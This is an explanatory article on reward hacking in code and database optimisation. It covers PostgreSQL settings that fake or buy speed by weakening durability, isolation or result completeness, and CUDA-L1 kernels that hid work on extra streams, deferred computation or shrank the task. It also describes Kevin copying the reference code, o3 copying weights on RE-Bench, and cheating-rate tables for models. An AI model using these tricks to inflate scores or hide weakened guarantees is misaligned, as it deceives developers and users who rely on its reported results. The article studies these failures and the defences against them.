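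PostgreSQL 19 adds another way to influence a query's plan. Its `pg_stash_advice` extension automatically applies stored plan advice when a matching query arrives, according to the release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026). The advice does not have to appear in the query, so comparing the SQL of two runs would not reveal it.

### Estimated cost can fall while nothing gets faster

Some trainers reward a low estimated cost instead of a short running time, as Marcus and Papaemmanouil did. If the model can also set the cost parameters, it can make the estimate arbitrarily low.

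The reason is in the formula. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Performance Tuning with Optimal Exploration of Optimizer Cost Model Parameter Space*, write the estimated cost of a PostgreSQL plan as a sum of five products:

cost = n₁ × `seq_page_cost` + n₂ × `random_page_cost` + n₃ × `cpu_tuple_cost` + n₄ × `cpu_index_tuple_cost` + n₅ × `cpu_operator_cost`

Each n is the planner's estimate of how many times the plan performs that operation. Parallel plans add similar terms for their workers. The cost of sorting N rows is about 2 × N × log₂N × `cpu_operator_cost`, which grows faster than the number of rows but is still proportional to the parameter. For the 10,000 rows of `tenk1`, the sorting cost is 664. Adding the 445 for reading the table gives 1,109, which matches the planner's figure.

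Halving every cost parameter halves the estimated cost of every plan. In the larger-table example, the estimate for the full scan drops from 22,500 to 11,250 and the estimate for the index scan from 24,000 to 12,000. The full scan still has the lower estimate, so the planner chooses the same plan and the query takes the same time. But a reward equal to the old estimated cost divided by the new one would be 2, and dividing the parameters by a thousand would make it 1,000.

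Estimated costs also determine whether PostgreSQL compiles parts of a query into machine code just before running it, which is called JIT compilation. It does this when the estimated cost passes a threshold, normally 100,000. Halving an estimated cost of 150,000 would therefore switch compilation off and could change the running time, unless the model also halved the threshold. PostgreSQL's developers disabled JIT by default in version 19 because they had found this use of estimated costs unreliable.

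The table compares how four changes affect the two possible rewards. The first two rows use the invented million-row database table, and the others use the manual's measurements.

| Change | Estimated cost | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve every cost parameter | 22,500 to 11,250 | unchanged |
| Lower `random_page_cost` from 4 to 1.1 | 22,500 to 6,600 | 0.5 s to 30 s on the hard disk, but probably shorter in memory |
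| Set three parallel settings to zero | 118.50 to 70.96 | 0.073 ms to 11.858 ms |
| Switch off sequential scans on a tiny table | 1.09 to 8.15 | 0.033 ms to 0.098 ms |

The first three changes would all earn a reward based on estimated cost, even though the first saves no time and the third wastes a great deal. A reward based on measured time would give nothing for the first change and penalise the third. Apart from the noise and leaks already described, measured time can improve only if the execution changes.

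The trainer still has to decide what to time. PostgreSQL's command `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs a query and reports an execution time, which leaves out the time spent planning the query and sending the results to the user. In the small join above, planning takes 0.485 milliseconds, more than six times as long as execution. A reward that counted only execution time would not penalize settings that make the planner search longer for a good plan.

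### How much time can settings save?

An average speedup can hide a large loss of time. If queries 16b and 24b each take a minute at the default settings, switching off nested loops for both cuts the first to 20 seconds and raises the second to almost 50 minutes. The speedups are 3 and 0.02, which average to about 1.5. Averaging their logarithms would show a large loss, but with the lower limit of −0.5 that Mahmud and colleagues put on their reward for kernels, the average is +0.54.

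Bao, by Marcus and colleagues, avoids this problem by choosing switch settings separately for each query. The ordinary planner produces one plan for each set of switches, and a neural network predicts how long each plan will take. Bao usually runs the plan predicted to be fastest but sometimes tries another to learn more. After about an hour of training, it beat the ordinary planner. Bao can only turn methods on and off, so it cannot raise a memory limit or lower an estimate by changing cost parameters. Its main disadvantage is extra planning time, which can outweigh the gain on short queries.

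Wu and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, tested how much changing only the cost parameters can reduce a query's running time. They fixed `seq_page_cost` at 1, since only the ratios between the parameters matter, and varied each of the other four in the table of defaults from a tenth to ten times its default. They tuned each query separately on PostgreSQL 17.4, with the data on hard disks, and emptied the memory caches before every run.

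Their search relies on estimated cost being a simple sum. The possible values of four parameters form a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. If the planner chooses the same plan at every corner, it must choose that plan everywhere inside the box. If the plans differ, the search cuts every range in half and repeats the test on the smaller boxes. It then runs the different plans it has found and keeps the fastest. The table gives total running times in minutes for this search and for a random search that tries 100 combinations per query.

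| Set of queries | Default settings | Random search | Full search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPC-H (business reports) | 17.22 | 14.29 | 9.92 |
| TPC-DS (more complex reports) | 171.68 | 81.30 | 72.79 |
| Join Order Benchmark | 138.75 | 73.81 | 73.08 |
| STATS (a test of row estimates) | 13.99 | 10.51 | 10.13 |

Changing four numeric settings nearly halved the total running time of the Join Order Benchmark, which includes queries 16b and 24b. Random guessing did almost as well as the full search, so a model rewarded for measured time would not need to know much about databases to find such gains.

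The savings are probably mostly real, though each total adds up the fastest plans found, which overstates them a little. The totals also leave out queries that took more than 20 minutes at the default settings, including three from TPC-H that tuning could not improve. The test conditions put the defaults at a disadvantage too, because the default `random_page_cost` is based on the assumption that most random reads come from memory, and the caches were empty. But Wu and colleagues also found benefits when the data was already in memory, and on a server whose other settings they had tuned first.

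The best value of `random_page_cost` varied widely between queries on the same disks, so tuning did more than make the planner's description of the hardware more accurate. It led the planner to choose plans it would otherwise have rejected, often because its row estimates were wrong. In one TPC-H query, the default plan used an index and took about 19 seconds, while the best plan read the table sequentially and took about 4 seconds.

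Some of the gains came from using more processors. For query 47b in STATS, the default plan was a hash join with two parallel processes, which took about 21 seconds. The fastest plans used the same kind of join with three processes and took about 13 seconds. The model would get the same reward for these plans as for an equally fast plan that needed less work. Whether using more processors should count as cheating depends on what the task allows.

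Finding good settings also takes time. Testing the plans for the Join Order Benchmark took 34.5 hours, even though the system stopped each plan once it had run longer than the best one so far. Tuning saved about 66 minutes each time the whole benchmark ran, so recovering the testing time would take 32 runs. Wu and colleagues reduced the testing time further by skipping plans that shared their slowest steps with a plan already tested.

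Pavlo, in *The Final Boss of Agents*, a talk from May 2026, compares several kinds of tuning on the same benchmark. Pavlo, a database researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used PostgreSQL 16 and reported the following total running times:

| What the tools changed | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 400 |
| Server settings | 278 |
| Options for individual queries | 253 |
| Indexes | 208 |
| Query options, then server settings, then indexes | 135 |
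| Server settings, then indexes, then query options | 78 |
| All three together (Proto-X) | 47 |

Choosing the query options last gave a running time of 78 seconds instead of 135, presumably because options that suit a database without the new indexes may not suit it once the indexes are added.

Proto-X uses reinforcement learning to choose all three kinds of change together. It groups similar choices, so what it learns from a 32-gigabyte memory buffer also helps it predict the effect of a 33-gigabyte one. It made the benchmark run 8.5 times faster without rewriting any queries, but tuning took 12 hours, and it has to train again for each new database. When Pavlo used a language model to suggest starting points from earlier tuning runs, the tuning time fell to 50 minutes and the benchmark's running time fell to 29 seconds.

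At default settings, the Join Order Benchmark took 400 seconds on Pavlo's server and 138.75 minutes on Wu and colleagues' machine, about 20 times as long. The two teams used different hardware and different versions of PostgreSQL, and Wu and colleagues emptied the caches before each query. These differences in test conditions changed the running time more than Proto-X's tuning did.

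## When is a changed setting an improvement, and when is it gaming?

Switching off a plan option is a standard way to get a better plan, and it is the only method Bao uses. If someone asks for a faster query and the model speeds it up by changing a setting, the model has arguably done its job.

People who build tuning tools take this view for granted. *External vs. Internal* (Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues, 2019) lists four things administrators can change: physical design such as indexes, configuration settings, hardware, and hints for individual queries. *UDO* (Wang, Trummer and Basu, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to choose the first two, with measured performance as the reward. It can forbid nested loops, change `random_page_cost`, or switch off sequential scans once it has created the right indexes. *λ-Tune* (2024) uses a language model to propose the changes. It tested only five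 proposals to find its best configuration for one benchmark. That configuration raised memory limits, altered planner settings and added indexes.

Such gains are possible even on a database that specialists have already tuned. In *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021) tuned copies of an issue-tracking database at the bank Société Générale. Machine learning improved performance by 45% over the settings the bank's own specialists had chosen.

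Default settings are also only guesses about hardware and data, so a model that overrides a bad guess is correcting a mistake. Such changes are improvements as long as the user wants a short running time and nothing else has got worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that systems built to maximise a fixed objective often satisfy the task as defined but not as intended. To tell whether a changed setting does both, one has to check what it affected besides the running time.

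### Six things a faster time can mean

| What changed besides the time | Database example |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: same rows, guarantees and resources | New cost parameters lead the planner to a better plan |
| A cost that the reward leaves out | A sort gets 1 GB of memory instead of 4 MB |
| A guarantee | The database confirms a transaction before saving it to disk |
| The task | A text search returns only some of the matching rows |
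| The baseline | The tester compares a tuned server with one on unsuitable defaults |
| The measurement | The query does its work after the timer stops |

A changed setting is an improvement if it gives the query a better plan and changes nothing else, as with the TPC-H query that Wu and colleagues cut from 19 seconds to 4, and it is gaming if it corrupts the measurement. Other cases depend at least partly on what the user has allowed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. A rate that counted every answer containing a `SET` command would be worse still, because it would mix gaming with good tuning.

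A setting can also change the task without changing the SQL. PostgreSQL's `gin_fuzzy_search_limit` applies to GIN indexes, which are common in text search. The default is zero, meaning no limit. At 1,000, a search with many thousands of matches returns a random selection of roughly 1,000. That may suit a web page that shows ten results, but it would make a count of all matching documents wrong.

The model could corrupt the timing measurement by using a cursor, which lets a client collect a query's rows in batches. PostgreSQL's `DECLARE CURSOR` prepares the query but normally doesn't run it until the client fetches rows. If the timer stops when the declaration returns, and the correctness checker fetches the rows afterward, a one-minute query can appear to take a millisecond and still return the correct rows.

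In *InferenceBench* (2026), which asks AI agents to speed up a server running a language model, one agent's server recorded 6.4 nanoseconds per token, less time than a processor typically needs for one read from main memory. Judging by the logs, the agent had subverted the measurement. Its server still passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

#### The choice of baseline

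Van Aken, Yang and colleagues also measured how much the baseline matters. They ran TPC-C, a standard test that imitates order processing, on several database versions. For one configuration, they followed the documentation and changed only two settings, the size of the main memory cache and the size of the log files. The table gives transactions per second.

| Configuration | MySQL 8.0 | PostgreSQL 12.3 |
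| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults | 80 | 996 |
| Two settings from the documentation | 1,062 | 1,929 |
| Best machine-tuned configuration | 1,136 | 2,134 |

On MySQL, machine tuning was 14 times better than the defaults but only 7% better than the two documented settings. Someone who runs the defaults would get the whole 14-fold gain, but 7% is a much more accurate measure of the tuner's skill. The defaults suit very small machines. *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning* (Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, 2017) reports that MySQL's defaults in 2016 assumed a computer with 160 MB of memory.

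### A gigabyte for every sort

Suppose a report sorts rows that take up 0.9 GB in memory, on a server with 32 GB. With `work_mem` at 4 MB, the sort writes temporary files to disk and the report takes 12 seconds. Raising `work_mem` to 1 GB cuts the time to 4 seconds. The report runs three times as fast and returns the same rows, and the timing is accurate.

Now suppose 100 people run the report at once and their sorts need 90 GB. If the operating system and the database's shared cache take 8 GB, the remaining 24 GB is enough for 26 sorts. PostgreSQL does not make the other 74 wait for memory, so the operating system may start moving memory to disk, which slows everything down, or it may kill a database process. If it kills a process, PostgreSQL normally disconnects all its users and restarts. At the old setting, the 100 sorts would have needed about 0.4 GB in total. The reports would have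 been slow but probably would have finished.

Sharing the 24 GB equally would give each sort 240 MB. That is too little for this report, so its sort would use the disk again and lose at least part of the speedup.

A simple limit on the setting would not prevent this. In *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, Van Aken (2021) explains that the tuning service OtterTune uses the available hardware to calculate a permitted range for each setting. Such a range rules out 64 GB on a 32 GB server, but it would allow 1 GB unless the calculation also included the number of simultaneous sorts.

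Some memory problems do show up in an ordinary test. When Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues enlarged MySQL's main cache from 10 MB to 3 GB, response times improved until the cache reached 1.5 GB, then got worse because the machine ran out of memory. All queries share that cache, so a test with one user shows its full memory use, unlike with `work_mem`.

One remedy is to include a penalty for resource use in the reward. In one of UDO's objectives, the score is −d − σt, where d is the disk space used, t is the running time and σ is the amount of disk space that counts as much as one second. If σ is 1 GB per second, a 2 GB index has to save more than two seconds to raise the score. A penalty for memory could work the same way, but the right penalty depends on the server. If the report runs alone at night, nothing else would use the spare memory, so the model should use it.

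### Weaker guarantees

When a database confirms a transaction, it normally guarantees that the change will survive a crash. To provide this guarantee, called durability, it records the change in a log and forces the log onto permanent storage before confirming. *Group Commit Self-Clocks* (2026) explains that each forced write, or flush, has a large fixed overhead, so databases often save several transactions with one flush.

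PostgreSQL lets an administrator give up some of this protection for speed:

| Setting switched off | What a crash can do |
| --- | --- |
| `synchronous_commit` | Lose recently confirmed transactions, without corrupting the data |
| `full_page_writes` | Corrupt data, possibly without anyone noticing |
| `fsync` | Corrupt the database beyond recovery |

A model that can only send SQL commands through an ordinary account can still change `synchronous_commit`, because that setting can vary from one transaction to the next, but it can't change `fsync`, which applies to the whole server.

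Some ways to reduce flushing overhead are safer but may earn a smaller reward. For example, `commit_delay` makes PostgreSQL wait briefly so that more transactions can share a flush, while still guaranteeing that committed transactions survive a crash. *Group Commit Self-Clocks* tested a range of values for this setting and found no reliable benefit. A reward based only on speed could therefore favour settings that give up the guarantee.

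Giving up crash protection for speed is sometimes the right choice. According to PostgreSQL's manual, it is safe to turn off `fsync` while loading a new database from a backup, or for data that the user will throw away and recreate. *Weakly Durable High-Performance Transactions* (2021) describes a storage system whose users choose how many seconds of recent work they are willing to lose. It is gaming when the model makes this choice for a user who expected full protection.

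A setting can also weaken isolation, the guarantee that limits how far transactions running at the same time can affect one another. Suppose a transaction adds up all savings accounts and then all current accounts, and between the two steps a customer moves £100 from savings to current. MySQL's default level, `REPEATABLE READ`, gives both steps the same snapshot of the data, so the £100 counts once. Under `READ COMMITTED`, the second step reads the balances after the transfer, so the £100 counts twice. `READ COMMITTED` is PostgreSQL's default, and many applications work well with it, but switching to it is dangerous when an application relies on `REPEATABLE READ`.

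A model that tunes only read-only queries, such as those in the Join Order Benchmark, gains little from changing durability settings. These settings matter much more in TPC-C, where only 8% of transactions are read-only, according to *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021).

### What tuners forbid

Builders of database tuners recognised this problem years before language models began writing queries. Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues warn that if an agent finds that it can improve its objective by not flushing the log, "then it will make that change". Because the agent cannot determine whether the organisation accepts the risk, they want developers to put such settings out of its reach. Pavlo and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Database and Data Analytic Systems*, extend the rule to anything that needs a human value judgement.

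OtterTune followed this rule in 2017 with a blacklist of settings for each database version, which administrators could extend. In a later account, Van Aken names `fsync` and `full_page_writes` as forbidden settings for PostgreSQL, and the setting for flushing the log at each commit as one for MySQL. People had to write the list because automatic detection of possible data loss was outside the scope of Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues' work.

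Crashes are easier to handle than the risk of data loss because they show up during testing. When a configuration crashes the database, *LlamaTune* (2022) scores it as a quarter of the worst throughput seen so far, so the tuner learns to avoid it. A configuration that would lose data in a power cut still gets a good score if the power stays on during the test. *LlamaTune* excludes settings for debugging, security and file paths from its search, but does not mention durability among the exclusions.

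#### AgenticDB

*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in June 2026) adds a check on the meaning of the test. A language model reads performance statistics, identifies a bottleneck and proposes changes to the database or operating system. AgenticDB applies the changes, runs the workload and gives the model the results for the next round. The model's weights stay fixed, so AgenticDB searches for a good configuration rather than training the model with reinforcement learning.

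Each proposal first goes through a Validator, which uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It checks that the parameter exists and that its value has the right type and lies within the allowed range and hardware limits. It also rejects known dangerous parameters, known conflicts, and changes to the benchmark's protected settings or meaning. The model must revise any rejected proposal. If an accepted change causes a failure, a separate Recovery component repairs it or restores the last safe configuration.

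Yang and colleagues give three examples:

| Proposed change | Problem | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `transaction_isolation=READ-COMMITTED` in MySQL | Changes the meaning of the benchmark | Validator rejects it |
| `kernel.sched_migration_cost_ns` in the operating system | Parameter not supported | Validator rejects it |
| `wal_level=minimal` in PostgreSQL | Conflicts with other log settings | PostgreSQL fails to restart and Recovery repairs it |

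The isolation check took less than 0.01 seconds. Yang and colleagues calculate that it saved 89.86 seconds: 1.87 to apply the change, 84.31 to run the benchmark and 3.68 to undo it. But a tuner without the check would normally keep a change that raised its score. More importantly, the check kept the weaker isolation level from being scored.

The PostgreSQL failure shows the limits of fixed rules. Yang and colleagues mention this same conflict in their introduction, yet the proposal got past the Validator. The mistake is obvious when a server will not restart, but a weakened guarantee can go unnoticed for months. Yang and colleagues don't report how many harmful proposals the Validator caught or missed overall.

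Their performance results raise a related doubt. Each score below is the number of transactions per second divided by the response time that 95% of requests stay within, so higher throughput and shorter waits both raise the score.

| Workload | Best earlier tuner | AgenticDB | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MySQL, reading | 366 | 397 | 8.5% |
| MySQL, writing | 1,638 | 7,172 | 337.7% |
| PostgreSQL, reading | 483 | 1,084 | 124.3% |
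| PostgreSQL, writing | 5,210 | 15,725 | 201.8% |

On both databases, the gain is larger for writes, where durability settings matter. Yang and colleagues also name `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit`, the MySQL setting that OtterTune excludes from tuning, as a possible remedy when flushing the log is the bottleneck. Its default is already the safest value, so any change weakens the durability guarantee. Yang and colleagues do not report the setting's value in the winning configurations.

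Weaker durability may therefore explain part of the gain, but legitimate changes may too. Operating-system changes alone raised the MySQL writing score by 24%, and larger log files can speed up writing without reducing durability.

### One setting that helps every query

Suppose a model begins every answer with `SET random_page_cost = 1.1`. The training server keeps all its data in memory, and the line makes every query twice as fast while returning the same rows, keeping the same guarantees and using the same resources. The change improves the configuration, but it shows no skill at planning individual queries, because the model uses the same setting for all of them. An administrator could get the same result by editing one line of the server's configuration file.

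Whether a changed setting counts as success depends on the purpose of the training. If the owner wanted a faster server, the model succeeded by finding a good setting. If the developers wanted a model that can choose plans for individual queries, they should give the baseline the same setting. The model's speedup then falls from 2x to 1x. If a second model makes the same change and also picks useful hints for each query, its speedup might fall from 2.4x to 1.2x, leaving a 20% gain that comes from planning.

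The shared setting can also make it harder for the model to learn to plan. While only some answers in a GRPO group contain the line, its speedup can outweigh the smaller gains from good hints. Once every answer contains it, a reward based on the raw speedup again depends on the hints. A single milestone for being more than 5% faster would be worse, because every answer with the line would earn the same reward unless its hints did serious harm.

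"Every query" also refers only to the queries and machines in the test. Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues found the best MySQL configuration for each of three workloads, and each configuration was the worst of the three on one of the other workloads. Switching from the first configuration to the third cut response times by 90% on the third workload but raised them by 3,500% on the first. A model trained to write `SET random_page_cost = 1.1` every time may also write it on a server with hard disks, where that setting made the earlier million-row query far slower.

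## What have models rewarded for fast code done to raise their scores?

The best evidence comes from models that write GPU kernels, because several teams have trained such models on measured speed and published what went wrong. In *CUDA-L1* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. In their first version, almost a third of the trained model's kernels looked fast only because of a fault in the timer.

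The case is also the closest published parallel to a model gaming a database through its settings, because one of the model's tricks was to change the numbers that define the task.

### How CUDA-L1 learned

The training had three stages. The model first imitated working kernels written by other language models. It then wrote kernels and trained on those that ran and gave the right answers. Only the third stage, which used GRPO, rewarded speed, measured as the speedup over the PyTorch reference. A kernel counted as correct if its outputs matched the reference on 1,000 random inputs. Earlier work had used five, which Li and colleagues considered too few.

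The third stage also differs from ordinary GRPO in that each prompt contains two earlier kernels for the same task, with their measured speedups, and asks the model to work out why one is faster before writing a better one. The system stores every successful kernel and favors high-scoring ones when it picks these examples. If a kernel's speedup is false, the update still makes similar code more likely, and the kernel can also appear in later prompts as a good example.

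### Four routes to a false speedup

The most common exploit used streams, which are separate queues of work on one GPU. The timer placed a start mark and an end mark in the main stream and measured the time between them. The model learned to write kernels that opened extra streams and did their work there. The main stream then had little to do, so it reached the end mark almost at once, while the computation was still running. After recording the end time, the test program waited for the whole GPU to finish, so the answers were complete and correct when it checked them.

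Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%), and it produced an overall 18-fold speedup. If that figure is the average over all 250 tasks, and the other 168 kernels averaged about a threefold speedup, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold.

A second exploit delayed the computation until after the clock had stopped. The kernel returned an object that looked like an answer but held only the inputs and instructions for combining them. The computation ran when the correctness check read the numbers. GitHub users discovered this exploit after Li and colleagues published their code there.

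Some of the model's code also made the task smaller by reducing values that KernelBench sets, such as the batch size (how many inputs the kernel processes at once) and the dimensions of the data. Code that processes 16 images when the task calls for 128 does an eighth of the work. Li and colleagues don't explain how such code passed the correctness check, and they give no count for any exploit except the one with streams.

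Finally, some kernels saved their results and reused them. They identified each input by its address in memory, so they returned the old answer when a new input occupied the same address. The old answer should normally fail the check, but the check tolerates small differences, and in a few cases the answer was close enough to pass. For instance, averaging millions of random numbers gives nearly the same result every time.

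All four have plausible counterparts in a database:

| What the kernel did | Why it looked fast | Database counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved work to another stream | The timer watched only the main stream | Handing the query to a background process |
| Returned an unfinished answer | The work ran during the correctness check | Declaring a cursor and leaving the rows to be fetched later |
| Reduced batch sizes or dimensions | There was less to compute | Setting `gin_fuzzy_search_limit`, so a search returns only some matches |
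| Reused a saved result | There was nothing to compute | Reading a table of answers saved by an earlier run |

The third row is the closest to gaming the reward by changing settings, because a few numbers can change while the method of computation stays the same. The similarity is only partial, since a smaller batch leaves out part of the answer and most planner settings don't. A strict comparison with the full-size output should catch the smaller batch. It cannot catch work run on another stream, however many random inputs it uses, because the output is correct.

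### Repairing the test

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream the kernel has used before marking the end. To stop unfinished answers, the test now requires each answer to be an ordinary PyTorch array on the right device, with memory allocated at a valid address. The prompt forbids reusing earlier results and changing the task's values, but Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the timing exploit. This makes sense, since training keeps reinforcing cheating that earns a reward, whatever the prompt says.

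They also built an unusually careful timing procedure. Each candidate kernel gets its own GPU for 30 minutes, enough for tens of thousands to a million rounds. Each round runs the reference and the candidate in random order, so that neither always benefits from a warm cache. The system divides the measured speedups into seven groups and averages each group. If the seven averages differ too much, it discards the measurement. Otherwise, it takes their median and rounds it towards 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11.

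If a kernel appears more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, the system times it again on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the first measurement only if the second is within 10% of it.

Nearly all of these measures protect against noise. They do little against an exploit in the code, which gives the same false time on every run, in either order and on any GPU. Kernels that ran their work on another stream, where the timer missed it, would also have passed the second measurement if the timer had not been fixed.

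To catch exploits, Li and colleagues added a checking model that reads the code whenever the reward jumps sharply. The model also sees the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. This should work well against variations on known exploits, but new ones are harder to catch, and an exploit that raises the reward in small steps might never trigger the check. Li and colleagues publish no figures on how many exploits the checker caught or how much legitimate code it rejected.

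#### Smoothing the reward

The last repair limits how much the model can gain from one very high score. Li and colleagues subtract the mean reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to the range −1.5 to 1.5. They chose 1.5 because they regard a 1.5-fold speedup as a significant achievement. But after the division, the limit is 1.5 standard deviations, which could correspond to almost any speedup.

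GRPO then normalises the rewards again within each group, which may cancel the smoothing. In the earlier group of eight programs, one had a false speedup of 18. If the smoothing uses that group's mean and standard deviation, it cuts that program's score from 2.65 to 1.5, but GRPO's normalisation raises it back to 2.64. The best of the other seven programs ends at −0.32, so training still makes it less likely. Smoothing against the rewards from many tasks could work better, but Li and colleagues don't specify which rewards they use.

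### How much of the speedup was real?

After the repairs, the average speedup was 3.12, down from 18 in the early version, and the median was 1.42. The table compares the final kernels with four baselines on the same type of GPU. The last baseline uses CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with little overhead. Li and colleagues had Claude 4 write the CUDA Graphs versions, and 229 of the 250 worked.

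| Baseline | Average speedup | Median speedup | Kernels more than 1% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PyTorch | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| `torch.compile` | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| `torch.compile`, low-overhead mode | 2.88 | 1.67 | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA Graphs | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |

The averages depend heavily on a few kernels. The fastest ran 120 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, and that kernel alone contributes 0.48 to the average of 3.12. The median better reflects what a user would gain on a typical task. Compared with CUDA Graphs, more than a third of the kernels brought no real improvement.

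A huge speedup can be legitimate, however. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference code builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication, mostly by zeros. The model's kernel instead multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast. A rule that rejected every speedup above 18 times would have excluded this kernel, one of the model's best ideas.

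Reinforcement learning also produced real gains in speed. After the first two stages, which did not reward speed, the average speedup was 1.36 and the median 1.09. Ordinary GRPO raised them to 2.41 and 1.33, and the version with scored examples in the prompt reached 3.12 and 1.42. The kernels also ran faster than ordinary PyTorch on four other types of GPU, with median speedups between 1.18 and 1.34. These results appear to come from the same 250 tasks that Li and colleagues used in training, so they may overstate what the model would achieve on new ones.

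### Kevin and the copied reference

*Kevin*, a paper from Stanford and the software company Cognition AI, reports a cruder kind of gaming. An early 7-billion-parameter model often could not write a working kernel and frequently returned the PyTorch reference code instead.

Sometimes the model copied the reference outright. Sometimes it wrapped a faulty kernel in an error handler, so that the program fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. And sometimes it wrote a kernel but defined the final program as an empty extension of the reference, so the kernel was never used.

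Copying the reference doesn't make the code any faster, but it earns a higher reward than writing a slower kernel. A wrong kernel gets 0, and a correct one gets 0.3 plus its speedup. A copy is correct and has a speedup of 1, so it gets 1.3, while an original kernel that runs at half the reference's speed gets 0.8. Even the finished *Kevin* model would often have earned more by copying. Its successful attempts, each the best of eight turns, averaged about 0.87 times PyTorch's speed, for a reward of about 1.17.

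GRPO makes copying worse when the task is too hard. *Kevin*'s single-turn training sampled 16 kernels for each task. If 15 fail and only a copy earns a reward, the copy gets an advantage of about 3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size. *Kevin* likewise concludes that copies were probably the only outputs earning a reward and so were disproportionately reinforced.

They responded by starting from a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve enough tasks honestly to give the training something better to reinforce. They also gave zero reward to any code that contained certain text:

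| What the model did | Text that now earns zero |
| --- | --- |
| Copied the reference | PyTorch's neural-network functions |
| Fell back on PyTorch after an error | `try` or `except` |
| Extended the reference with an empty program | `pass` |

These rules take little compute and are predictable, but they ban words instead of behaviour, so a legitimate program that contains `pass` or handles an error properly would get no reward.

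The stronger model found a subtler shortcut. Many tasks combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with several fast ones. The model wrote a kernel for the fast ones and left the convolution in PyTorch. A working engineer might do the same, because PyTorch's convolutions are highly tuned, and any speedup would be real. But the developers wanted a model that could write the difficult part, so they extended the zero-reward rule to cover this case. Whether such a shortcut is acceptable depends on the purpose of the training, as it does for a database setting that helps every query.

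Another experiment gave partial credit for kernels that compiled or ran without errors. The model then concentrated on producing code that compiled, whether or not it was correct.

The team also fixed a fault in KernelBench. The test program ran the reference first, and the new kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the new kernel first prevents this. The team also enlarged the inputs of many tasks, because much of the measured time had been the fixed time it takes to launch a kernel.

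On 100 tasks outside the training set, the finished model solved 82% in at least one of 16 attempts, up from 56% for the model it started from. The average speedup of the best attempt on each task rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The average over all attempts, with failures counted as zero, was only 0.40.

### Models scored on speed but not trained on that score

CUDA-L1 and *Kevin* used measured running time as a reward to update the model's weights, so the training could teach the exploit. Other tests record what an already trained model does when given a speed task, but they don't show whether a reward for speed taught it that behavior.

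The best-known example involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave it tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model further. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds. A solution counts only if it produces a model with almost the same weights as the original script does.

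The obvious shortcut is to skip the training and copy the reference model's weights, which are available for comparison. This cuts the running time to almost nothing, and the weights match perfectly. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, which describes a week-long replication, reports that METR found cheating in almost every run of this task.

The replication, which a participant in an AI safety course carried out in December 2025, ran the task ten times with o3. A second language model read each transcript and judged whether o3 had attempted the task honestly. It marked all ten runs as violations. The participant then tried several changes to the prompt:

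| Prompt | Runs judged as cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 10 of 10 |
| Added a sentence forbidding copying | No improvement |
| Longer, clearer instructions with the same ban | No improvement |
| Warned that cheating would lead to disqualification | 3 of 10 |
| Rewritten as a casual request from a colleague | Back to cheating |

Misunderstanding can't be the main explanation, because a direct ban on copying made no difference. The warning about disqualification reduced the number of cheating runs from ten to three. With only ten runs for each prompt, the true rates are uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. In the seven honest runs, o3 tried real improvements, such as switching off a memory-saving feature that slows training.

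The participant suspects that o3 recognised the task as a test, since some of its visible reasoning mentioned an automatic grader and a scoreboard. A threat of disqualification fits a competition, whereas the casual request may have been obviously artificial. This guess is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The participant had also checked the judging model on only a few examples, and an account on the blog of BlueDot, which ran the course, describes the warning's effect as brittle.

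o3 is not an isolated case among finished models, as *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports similar behaviour on realistic tasks in software optimisation.

### Do the newest models still cheat?

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further figures.

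| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

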